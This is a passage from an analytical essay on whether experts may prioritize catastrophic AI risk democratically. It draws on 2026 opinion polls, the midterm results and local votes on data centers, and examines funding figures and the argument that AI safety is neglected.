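A person can fear extinction without being a transhumanist, a utilitarian or a longtermist, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid it. The case for prioritizing AI risk may therefore not depend on the values they criticize. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Among the eight billion people alive today, that is about 30 million expected deaths, or 400,000 a year. The experts' estimate of 3% comes to 240 million, or about 3 million a year.

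Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. Someone who counts only deaths would consider AI a bigger problem than road accidents if she trusted the experts, but a smaller one if she trusted the superforecasters. A specialist who accepts the lower estimate and still ranks AI first must have a reason besides the death toll, such as the loss of future generations, and others can fairly ask her to state it.

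Another reply is that the field doesn't need to be representative. In a discussion of the paper on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter called Mau argued that people who are unsure which values are right may do better to specialize. If each moral community concentrates on what it cares about most, longtermists will dominate research on extinction and other people will dominate most other fields. Every community could then be better off by its own standards.

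A second commenter answered that specialization works less well the more a recommendation affects everyone else, as a plan for worldwide surveillance would. Mau mostly agreed, but pointed out that dominating a small research field doesn't let anyone dominate policy, because democratic governments also hear from many other groups.

Mau is right about research. Research groups can choose topics by their own values, just as a Catholic charity and a secular one can each run hospitals in the same city by theirs. But a country can have only one law on whether companies may build a dangerous AI system, and the people who care most about the subject have no special right to write it.

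Someone else in the discussion worried that, by the paper's standard, reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and Benjamin Lay should not have sought changes in policy. Lay was a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in Pennsylvania when most colonists accepted it. He could argue without anyone's permission, but a law against slavery had to pass the legislature. Pennsylvania's legislature passed one in 1780, 21 years after he died.

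### Researching, warning, spending and compelling

Cremer and Kemp reject the defense that scholars only explore ideas. They note that the UN Secretary-General and Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, had cited the field's ideas, and that a think tank was passing advice from the field's scholars to the British government. But politicians who take advice still make the decision and have to answer for it. Their objection is stronger when advisers hide a moral assumption in a definition, because then the politicians don't know what they are agreeing to.

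A researcher who chooses to study AI catastrophe imposes nothing on anyone, so she needs no public authorization. If taxpayers fund her, the authority to spend their money comes from the law behind the grant program, and legislators usually leave the choice of projects to scientists. (Private donors raise separate questions about power.)

A public warning doesn't need authorization either, but it must be honest. Someone who quotes the tournament experts' estimate of extinction risk should add that the superforecasters gave a far lower one. An official warning carries the government's prestige, so the agency that issues it should have some legal responsibility for the danger. The EPA's radon campaign, which left testing up to homeowners, stayed within these limits.

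People have to pay taxes, so a budget needs a legislature's approval, but each item doesn't need to rank high in a poll. In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide, though hardly anyone votes based on asteroid policy. A minister can fund AI oversight in the same way if legislators know what they are approving. The case for asking voters directly is stronger for larger sums. Moving $10 million is routine, but a party that planned to move half the health budget to AI should say so before an election.

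In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. They turned against him, and he gave up the seat in 1780. By Burke's reasoning, an elected politician may follow experts rather than the public on how highly to prioritize AI risk, provided that voters can find out and replace her.

A compulsory rule needs the clearest authority, because a company can't treat an order to stop training an AI system as advice. The regulator needs a law that covers the order, and the company needs a way to appeal. An agency that used a consumer fraud law to ban advanced AI would exceed its authority even if its experts were right about the danger. Christiano argues that a person who disregards a democratic law puts her own judgment above that of fellow citizens who had an equal say in making it. Specialists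 who lose a vote in the legislature can keep campaigning, but an official who enforced their proposal anyway would be treating everyone else as inferiors.

### People who can't answer the poll

National polls leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and an American company's mistake could harm the other 96%. Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. If so, a low ranking in an American poll is a poor excuse for exposing Indians or Nigerians to danger. But foreigners can speak for themselves, and their governments can negotiate, so their absence from American polls is a reason to consult them and doesn't give American experts the right to decide for them.

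Mau argued that it is undemocratic to favor a privileged living generation over future people, who have no vote, and compared the case to Reconstruction, when the Union put military governments in charge of the defeated Southern states to protect the rights of African Americans. The comparison shows that overriding a local majority can serve democracy. But freed people could say what they wanted, and after 1867 Black men in those states could vote for or against the politicians who claimed to help them. Future people can do neither, so they can't dismiss a self-appointed representative.

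It is also unclear what future people would want. They would presumably want a stable climate and cures for diseases as well as protection from AI, and a company that wanted to build AI faster could also claim to speak for them. Extinction is an especially strange case because it would leave no future people to object, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is wronged by never existing.

Giving future people votes by proxy would justify almost any policy. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10 quadrillion future people if humanity stays on Earth. If each had one vote, the eight billion people alive now would hold less than a millionth of the total, and whoever voted for the future people would win every time. A proxy holder who thought a war or the abolition of elections would lower the risk of extinction even slightly could approve it as easily as a safety rule.

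The paper describes a milder version of this danger. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers and then kept them. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has suggested that if some future technology made civilization easy to destroy, preventing this might require constant surveillance of everyone. Readers of the paper fairly objected that he offered this as a hypothesis and discussed the risk of tyranny at length, but a government could use his argument without these qualifications.

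Wales represents future people more modestly. Its Future Generations Commissioner can review public bodies' decisions but not overrule them. The bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any refusal to follow them. Such offices are fragile because they depend on living voters, whose short-sightedness they exist to correct. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. If voters couldn't remove the commissioner, the office would be safer from neglect, but nobody could correct a commissioner who misjudged what future people need.

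An AI catastrophe would take every later choice away from future people, which is a good reason for legislators to give the danger more weight than today's voters do. The same reason limits what a government may do on future people's behalf. People born in 2030 will be able to vote in 2048 to end a pause on dangerous AI development if it is still in force. But a permanent surveillance system that they couldn't vote to dismantle would also take choices away from them, so a government could hardly claim to be building it for them.

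## Does strong support for AI rules amount to a mandate for policy on catastrophic risk?

Strong support for AI rules comes close to a mandate for one policy on catastrophic risk: requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. It isn't a mandate for a ban or a long pause. Elected legislators may pass either without a mandate, as they do most laws, but they can't claim that voters asked for it.

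A mandate has to be specific enough to justify a particular policy, so a large majority for "regulation" isn't enough to show one. People might want rules about something other than catastrophe, or change their minds when they hear what the rules would cost. They might never have considered the question before and might answer differently next month. They might also care so little about the issue that politicians can safely ignore them.

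### What people say they want

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 American adults about AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Boston 25 News reports that about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI.

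Other news organizations found similar majorities. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and 62% of voters said AI could get out of control. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Respondents favored putting protection of the public interest ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%.

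The AI Policy Institute asked more detailed questions, but it has a stake in the answers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) described it as a new think tank that favored a cautious approach to AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 10 and 11 survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join. Volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for those differences.

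Several of its questions made voters choose between two policies.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

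The ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research showed they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was standards. At least two thirds of the people who chose it in the first question therefore didn't choose it in the second, and a senator could accurately cite either figure as the level of support for a ban. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI development completely, though many wanted to slow it.

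Voters agree much less about who should write the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 62% favored government-led standards, looks more decisive partly because it offered only two choices.

### Is the support about catastrophe?

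"Human control" of AI can mean having a person approve individual decisions or keeping an AI system from escaping its makers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Someone who calls human control extremely important may have only such decisions in mind.

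One person may also have both kinds of worry. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press for its story on the poll that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film about machines that try to wipe out humanity. If he said he supported human control of AI, his answer could be used to justify a retraining program as easily as a law on advanced AI.

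Some people want more AI regulation even though they expect AI to turn out well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of Americans who expected AI's impact to be very positive still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Nearly two thirds of all 1,330 citizens surveyed thought the same, according to the Miami Herald. The optimists presumably wanted regulation for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

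The AI Policy Institute did ask directly about losing control of AI, but its wording encouraged agreement. In one item, 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Voters who doubted the first claim but saw no harm in the second could not respond to each separately. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them.

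The same problem affects the most popular item. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The institute acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data center or licensing the specialized chips that companies use to train AI, so a voter's support for an off switch doesn't establish support for chip licensing.

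In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, the closest thing to a direct question about catastrophe. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and 21.6% said AI wasn't yet a threat. Many of them objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war, but people can reject that comparison and still want AI companies to test their products.

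So disagreement with the statement exaggerates opposition to safety rules. But agreement doesn't commit anyone to a policy, because the statement doesn't contain one. Polls rarely both name a policy and single out catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's standards come closest, but they would require companies to prevent AI both from evading human control and from being used to make biological weapons, so nobody can tell which danger persuaded people.

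### What if safety costs something?

The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument, but the question that produced the largest majority described mandatory standards and the absence of regulation without mentioning any drawback of the standards.

Other items included critics' arguments. When voters read that government testing could give officials too much influence over companies and slow American AI development, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. After a similar warning about red tape, 65% supported a formal safety review and 19% opposed it. Only 55% supported cooperating with other countries on safety standards, with 26% opposed, when the opponents' arguments mentioned China. These were different proposals, so the arguments may not explain all of the lower support, but a majority still supported each one.

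These arguments left out what a voter would personally give up. Hardly anyone feels "red tape" as a loss. Pollsters would test voters' support much better by asking about a review that might delay a new cancer treatment by two years, or a pause that would reduce the value of people's pensions.

Pollsters have examined the risk of falling behind China more than any other drawback of AI rules. In Fox's December poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But in September, CBS found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, while also wanting development to slow down. The United States could do both if China slowed down too, but that would probably require an agreement, and voters in Fox's May poll split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI regulation with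 other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The public clearly wants caution, but these polls don't show what it would want the United States to do if a rival refused to slow down.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment on how people trade one feature of a policy against another. It involved 14,239 people in seven countries, including China and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals that aimed either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

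People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. American respondents favored safety and preferred governments to companies, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules, much like the voters in Fox's poll.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results are better evidence of a real preference than answers to an agree-or-disagree question, because choosing safety meant giving up a proposal that promoted innovation. But the proposals left out how much innovation people would lose. They also covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the experiment shows a general preference for safety that might or might not extend to catastrophic risk.

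Polls can greatly overstate how many people will vote for a specific proposal. In 2016, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that they supported background checks on all gun buyers. That November, a ballot measure to require them passed in Nevada with just over half the vote, and a similar one failed in Maine. By then, voters had heard months of argument about the particular laws, including how they would affect someone who lends a rifle to a friend. A law on AI safety would presumably face similar arguments about its details.

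### Would people change their minds?

People's views on regulation have been fairly steady. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people couldn't ultimately control. The October 2026 poll's 62% came from a different question, but it suggests no dramatic change. In the AI Policy Institute's polls, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by 62% to 21% in July 2023 and by 56% to 18% in June 2026. These results are far more stable than the public's estimates of extinction risk.

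National support can hold steady even when many people change their minds. If a tenth of voters move from support to opposition while another tenth move the other way, the total stays the same. Pollsters would have to interview the same people repeatedly to find out how many hold a lasting opinion.

Stable views can also rest on mistakes. Some of the people who rejected the extinction statement thought an AI system could do only what its makers programmed it to do, or that someone could always turn it off. Correcting those beliefs might increase support for strict rules, while learning how much researchers disagree about the danger might reduce it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, which suggests that the support doesn't come mainly from ignorance. But the reason could also be that people who already worry about AI read more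 about it.

Pollsters can measure informed opinion by briefing people before asking what they want. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group, did this in an AI questionnaire that began with immediate concerns, such as AI programs that gave wrong information or treated some groups unfairly. A briefing like that can make opinions about AI better informed, but legislators would still learn little about what the public wants done about catastrophic risk. For that, respondents would need to hear the case for the danger, the superforecasters' doubts about it, and the likely costs of each policy.

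### Voters who don't notice

Suppose 70% of voters in a district support a strict AI rule, but only 2% of those supporters, or 1.4% of the electorate, would change their vote over it. Another 10% of voters oppose the rule, perhaps because they work in the industry, and 20% of those opponents, or 2% of the electorate, would change their vote over it. A politician who wants to win has reason to side with the opponents, even though supporters outnumber them seven to one.

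A majority's view is still legitimate when people hold it weakly. Citizens who clearly understood and approved a rule would have authorized it even if none of them would base a vote on it. But an election can't show that they approved, and nobody will punish a legislature that ignores them.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the public paid little attention, a situation he called quiet politics. Politicians depended on managers for expertise and had nothing to gain from challenging them. Business had much less control over rules on executive pay, which angered voters.

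Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found a related pattern in American state governments. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) compared public opinion with policy on 39 issues, such as abortion and gun control. State policy matched what most residents wanted only about half the time, but more often on issues that attracted more public attention. Part of this link may exist because politicians who already intend to do something popular have good reason to publicize it.

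Most rules on catastrophic AI risk would be quiet in Culpepper's sense. A testing law has to specify which AI systems it covers, who may inspect them, and what happens when one fails. AI companies know more about these details than almost anyone in Congress. A voter who wants AI systems to have an off switch is unlikely to notice a late amendment that lets each company define "off switch" for itself.

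However, AI differs from Culpepper's takeover rules because well-funded groups are on both sides. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has funding from the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and has funding from the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the technology industry, spent at least $54 million. Both groups got much of their money from people who build or invest in AI. Their competition makes it less likely that one lobby will write the rules unopposed, but it doesn't give ordinary voters more influence over the details.

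The two groups' election results are weak evidence of public opinion. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who had no real record on AI. Some of its winners don't share its views. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

The most expensive direct contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future put $8 million toward defeating him, Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss doesn't show that the AI industry beat public opinion or that voters don't care about AI safety, because the side with less money won and a primary in one district depends on many things besides AI. The result also hurt Leading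 the Future, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after his company's employees protested.

Opponents of regulation also have an easier task than its supporters. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a lobby that can't win over the public can still block one by persuading 41 senators. In 2013, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate with 54 votes in favor.

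### Was 2026 an AI election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and some commentators soon credited them with a mandate on AI. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column in which the journalist Casey Newton described a mandate to rein in data centers and the companies that build the most advanced AI.

The exit polls give this some support. In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major one. Those shares are high for an issue that had barely featured in earlier elections. But voters could name as many factors as they liked. In exit polls from CBS News (2026), about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the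 economy came first. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, so its results don't distinguish voters who cared only about their electricity bills from those who feared extinction.

Even people who want stricter AI rules have made modest claims about AI's effect on the election. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its effect on the congressional results as unclear. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local contests, though he thinks the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. These advocates and sympathetic journalists would benefit from claiming more, which makes their caution more convincing.

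Hashim's two claims are compatible because an election can change policy without giving a mandate for the change. Voters angry about prices elected Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI and have the legal authority to do so. Robert Dahl made this distinction in a 1990 article on presidential mandates, arguing that winning an election gives a president the right to govern but doesn't prove that voters support his policies.

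### Do votes against data centers count?

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centers. On the same day, voters in ten states favored new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other counts differ slightly. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall opposed data center development, and one campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

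What happened with data centers was almost the reverse of what happened with background checks. An October survey found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data center construction in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and the next month Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions. The towns that held votes were probably more hostile than average, but the results clearly show that people there felt strongly enough to act on their opposition, which most polls on AI safety can't show.

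The data center measures don't show that people were voting on catastrophic risk. Many capped the electricity a data center could use, often at 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. Others required voter approval before construction or merely advised officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A Florida organizer said that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door, according to a Capital B story republished by Mother Jones. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also lists noise and falling property values among the complaints.

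Some evidence suggests that people were also voting against AI itself. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This doesn't show which view came first, since living near a noisy data center might well lead someone to dislike AI.

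The AI Policy Institute's June survey provides better evidence. Voters preferred a local ban to data centers with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and job protection rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data center. Those rules wouldn't have reduced electricity bills or noise, so roughly a third of the ban's supporters apparently objected to unregulated AI more than to the building. Some people may instead have picked the regulated data center because it sounded like a compromise. The rules also covered worker retraining, so even people who responded to them may have been thinking about jobs.

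Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, voted to restrict data centers. But even if all of them had done so out of fear that AI would escape human control, they could have authorized only what Joliet may do with its own land. A company that can't build there can build somewhere else, and an AI system trained in another state or country is no less dangerous to the people of Joliet. Newton makes a similar point about the labs' ability to move. A rule on loss of control has to apply to an AI system wherever a company trains it, and no town can pass such a rule.

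The votes could still affect catastrophic risk. Hashim cites a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. Developing advanced AI takes enormous computing power, so a delay on that scale might slow progress more than many safety laws would. Specialists who think slower progress is safer may welcome this, but they shouldn't describe it as the public's decision about AI catastrophe, because most of the voters were deciding about something else. They might be just as satisfied if the same data centers were built in a desert.

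The ballot results are much more useful as a forecast. In the syndicated story on NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, says members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the industry's spending. Politicians who expected voters to punish them for regulating AI have good reason to reconsider, whatever the voters' motives were. That should help a bill on pre-release testing, which already has majority support in both parties. It would help a ban on more powerful AI much less, because most voters reject a ban when they can choose safety standards instead.

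Candidates can seek a mandate for a policy by campaigning on it. Gina Hinojosa promised Texans an immediate moratorium on new data centers and won the governorship, so she can claim some authority for it, even though high prices and the war with Iran also hurt her opponent's party. To claim comparable authority for limits on advanced AI, a candidate would have to campaign on them and explain their drawbacks. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety law for companies building the most advanced AI, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, but Bores, who had written a similar law, lost in the primary.

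## Is low public attention a reason to work on AI catastrophe?

Low public attention is a much weaker reason to work on AI catastrophe in 2026 than it was when hardly anyone paid for AI safety, meaning research and policy work to make advanced AI less dangerous. The argument is that if most people are worrying about something else, few will be trying to prevent AI catastrophe, so one more researcher or dollar should achieve more there than on a crowded problem. But donors now expect to give nearly $2 billion, and public attention is a poor guide to how much money and how many people a problem already has.

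The career advice organization 80,000 Hours argues in its guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that people are most likely to come across the problems everyone is already talking about, and that those probably aren't the ones where they can do the most good.

### Why a crowded problem offers less

Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, and tractability is how easily extra effort makes progress on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, turned the three factors into a formula in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the same factors under slightly different names and adds a fourth, how well a problem suits the person who would work on it.

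In the formula, each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources". This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

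So far this is true by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer neglected problems. That takes a further assumption about how progress slows as spending grows. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes one, which measures tractability by the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. For an easy problem the share might be 10% or more, and for a hard one 1%. If every doubling solves the same share, then the benefit *B* grows with the logarithm of the resources *R*:

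*B* = *k* × ln(*R*) + *c*

Here *k* reflects the problem's importance and tractability, and *c* is a constant. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, *k* ÷ *R*, where *R* is current spending. For the same *k*, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good on a problem with ten times the budget.

Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of spending should often add roughly the same expected benefit. Suppose a research problem yields nothing until someone solves it, and the total cost is as likely to fall between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million, or between $40 million and $80 million. Each of these doublings then adds the same chance of success, though it costs twice as much as the one before.

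Suppose one problem receives $100 million a year and another receives $10 billion. Solving either one completely would save 10 million lives, and doubling the spending on either would solve 1% of it.

| Extra money | Lives saved if the problem already gets $100 million | Lives saved if the problem already gets $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About 1,440 | About 14 |
| $100 million | 100,000 | About 1,440 |

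An extra $1 million saves about a hundred times as many lives on the neglected problem. With $100 million the advantage drops to about seventy times, because that much money doubles the smaller budget and uses up some of the cheap progress. A donor who still preferred the crowded problem would have to think it vastly larger or easier. (The formula fails for a problem that gets nothing at all, since it would make the first dollar infinitely valuable.)

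### Does money follow attention?

In polls about human extinction, Americans put nuclear war far ahead of AI. But private foundations gave only a few tens of millions of dollars a year for work on nuclear risk in the early 2020s, and the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, has since stopped funding it. Climate change came last in Gallup's midterm poll, yet it received $6 billion to $10 billion from philanthropists in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*.

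Funding for AI safety has also grown with little help from voters. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, compiles the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) for people seeking grants. The figures in its table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who didn't need the public to rank AI first before they gave.

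The 2026 total is rough. It counts some money twice, when one funder on the list gives to another, and several entries are planned spending. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, and by November 1 the foundation had not published the AI grants it said in June it was finalizing. Its program also covers AI's effects on young people, which have little to do with catastrophe.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives firmer figures for one large funder. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

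| Problem | Private giving per year |
|---|---|
| Climate change | $6 billion to $10 billion (2024) |
| AI safety | About $566 million (2025), $1.85 billion expected (2026) |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving only | $65 million (2025), over $150 million (2026, by September) |
| Nuclear risk | A few tens of millions (early 2020s) |

Private giving is only part of what each problem receives. Governments and companies invest well over a trillion dollars a year in clean energy, and the US government spends more than $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. No reliable total exists for what governments and AI companies spend on AI safety. The public programs that Manifund lists are modest. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies. As part of the project's coalition, the Canadian research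 organization CIFAR gave four alignment projects $165,000 each for a year (CIFAR, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. Organizations devoted to AI safety had about 400 staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, by a rough count that misses many university researchers and includes some people who work on other things. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, the technical work of keeping AI systems under human direction. Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes another 80,000 Hours estimate, that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from very capable AI. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000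 people.

Anyone who knows these figures learns nothing more about neglectedness from a poll. The public's ranking is at best a clue when nobody has added up the funding, and for nuclear war it would have been misleading.

### How much of the advantage is left?

Spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra dollar in 2026 does about 1/200 as much good as one in 2017, and less than a third as much as one in 2025.

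AI systems have also become far more capable, so researchers can test on real systems what they once had to imagine, and the danger may be closer. Both changes could make a dollar spent on AI safety more valuable. But people who learned in 2017 that AI safety was extremely neglected, and still give that as their main reason for working on it, are relying on a number that has since changed two-hundredfold.

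Climate philanthropy was 11 to 18 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2025. It will be about 3 to 5 times as large in 2026 if donors give what they plan and climate giving stays at its 2024 level. Counting clean energy investment would make the gap much larger. The right comparison depends on what the donor's money would do. A grant for climate advocacy is best compared with other advocacy grants, because a solar company's spending on panels isn't much of a substitute for advocacy.

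The comparison with biosecurity is more awkward for AI specialists. On Toby Ord's estimates, AI is three times as large a problem as engineered pandemics, but Coefficient Giving spends roughly five to seven times as much on AI as on biosecurity. If the two problems were equally tractable and nobody else funded either, Coefficient Giving's next dollar would do about twice as much against pandemics. Someone could still favor AI because governments already spend a great deal on pandemic preparedness, or because AI might help people make the pathogens. But low public attention doesn't help the case for AI, because the argument from neglect is stronger for biosecurity.

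Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donors. If they arrive, a project that can wait will probably get funded anyway. The grantmaker argues that the prospect of new donors is a reason to give sooner, because organizations need time to hire and plan, and money is worth more to them now than in two years. That seems right for building organizations, but less persuasive for a study that any competent team could finish in a month.

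### Maybe it's neglected for a reason

A problem can also lack money because it is small or because nobody knows how to make progress on it. The formula should account for this, since such a problem would score low on importance or tractability. But people guess at those two scores, and they may guess too high for a problem that others have examined and sensibly left alone.

This objection matters less when the neglect is extreme. Suppose a dollar looks 100 times as valuable on a neglected problem, but there is an even chance that funders stayed away because money can't help. The expected advantage is still fiftyfold, and it disappears only if the donor is 99% sure that money is useless. If the apparent advantage is only threefold, a two-thirds chance that money is useless eliminates it. So specialists could mostly ignore this objection in 2017, when AI risk was more neglected, but they can't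 now.

There is some evidence that people didn't have a good reason to neglect AI risk. Most members of the public never looked into the problem, so their inattention isn't a considered rejection of it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did look into it, and despite their doubts they still ranked AI first for extra funding.

### When the solution is a law

Low public attention hinders lobbying more than research. Researchers can try to work out whether an AI system is deceiving its testers even if voters don't care about AI risk, but lobbyists need voters to care, at least when an industry opposes their bill.

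Suppose low public attention leaves AI legislation with a quarter of the money that a more prominent cause attracts. Neglectedness then makes each dollar worth four times as much. But if low attention also makes a bill a tenth as likely to pass for a given effort, tractability falls to a tenth, and each dollar is worth only 0.4 times as much as it would be on the prominent cause. An advocate who counts public indifference as a reason to lobby but ignores its effect on the bill's chances will overestimate the value of lobbying by a factor of ten.

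Public indifference isn't always an obstacle to work on a threat. NASA's search for asteroids went ahead despite it, but no lobby opposed that search. AI does have a lobby, and some campaign spending on AI makes safety laws harder to pass, so it would be a mistake to count all of that spending as resources for AI safety.

### Objections to the heuristic itself

*Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness too much weight at the expense of individual traits. It objects, among other things, that some work does little or no good until it is complete. If a vaccine needs $1 billion and has $990 million, the last $10 million is the most valuable donation, even though the project is far from neglected. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is a fair reply to this objection only when nobody knows even roughly what the work will cost, as is surely the case for making advanced AI safe.

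The essay also objects that the heuristic doesn't account for how steeply returns diminish. If each dollar solves the same amount of the problem until none is left, earlier spending doesn't change the value of the next dollar. Defenders answer that importance and tractability describe the whole curve of returns, while neglectedness only locates a problem on it. They thereby concede much of the objection, because people usually score tractability with a single number, which can't describe a curve unless they have already assumed its shape.

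The most damaging objection is that neglectedness is weak evidence compared with even a quick look at the cause itself. *Evaluation Frameworks* makes a related point, that the three factors are only proxies for the true effect of extra effort. Neglectedness is still a reasonable rough filter for someone choosing among hundreds of causes, since nobody has time to study them all. But funders have now examined thousands of AI safety proposals, and those proposals are much better evidence than neglectedness.

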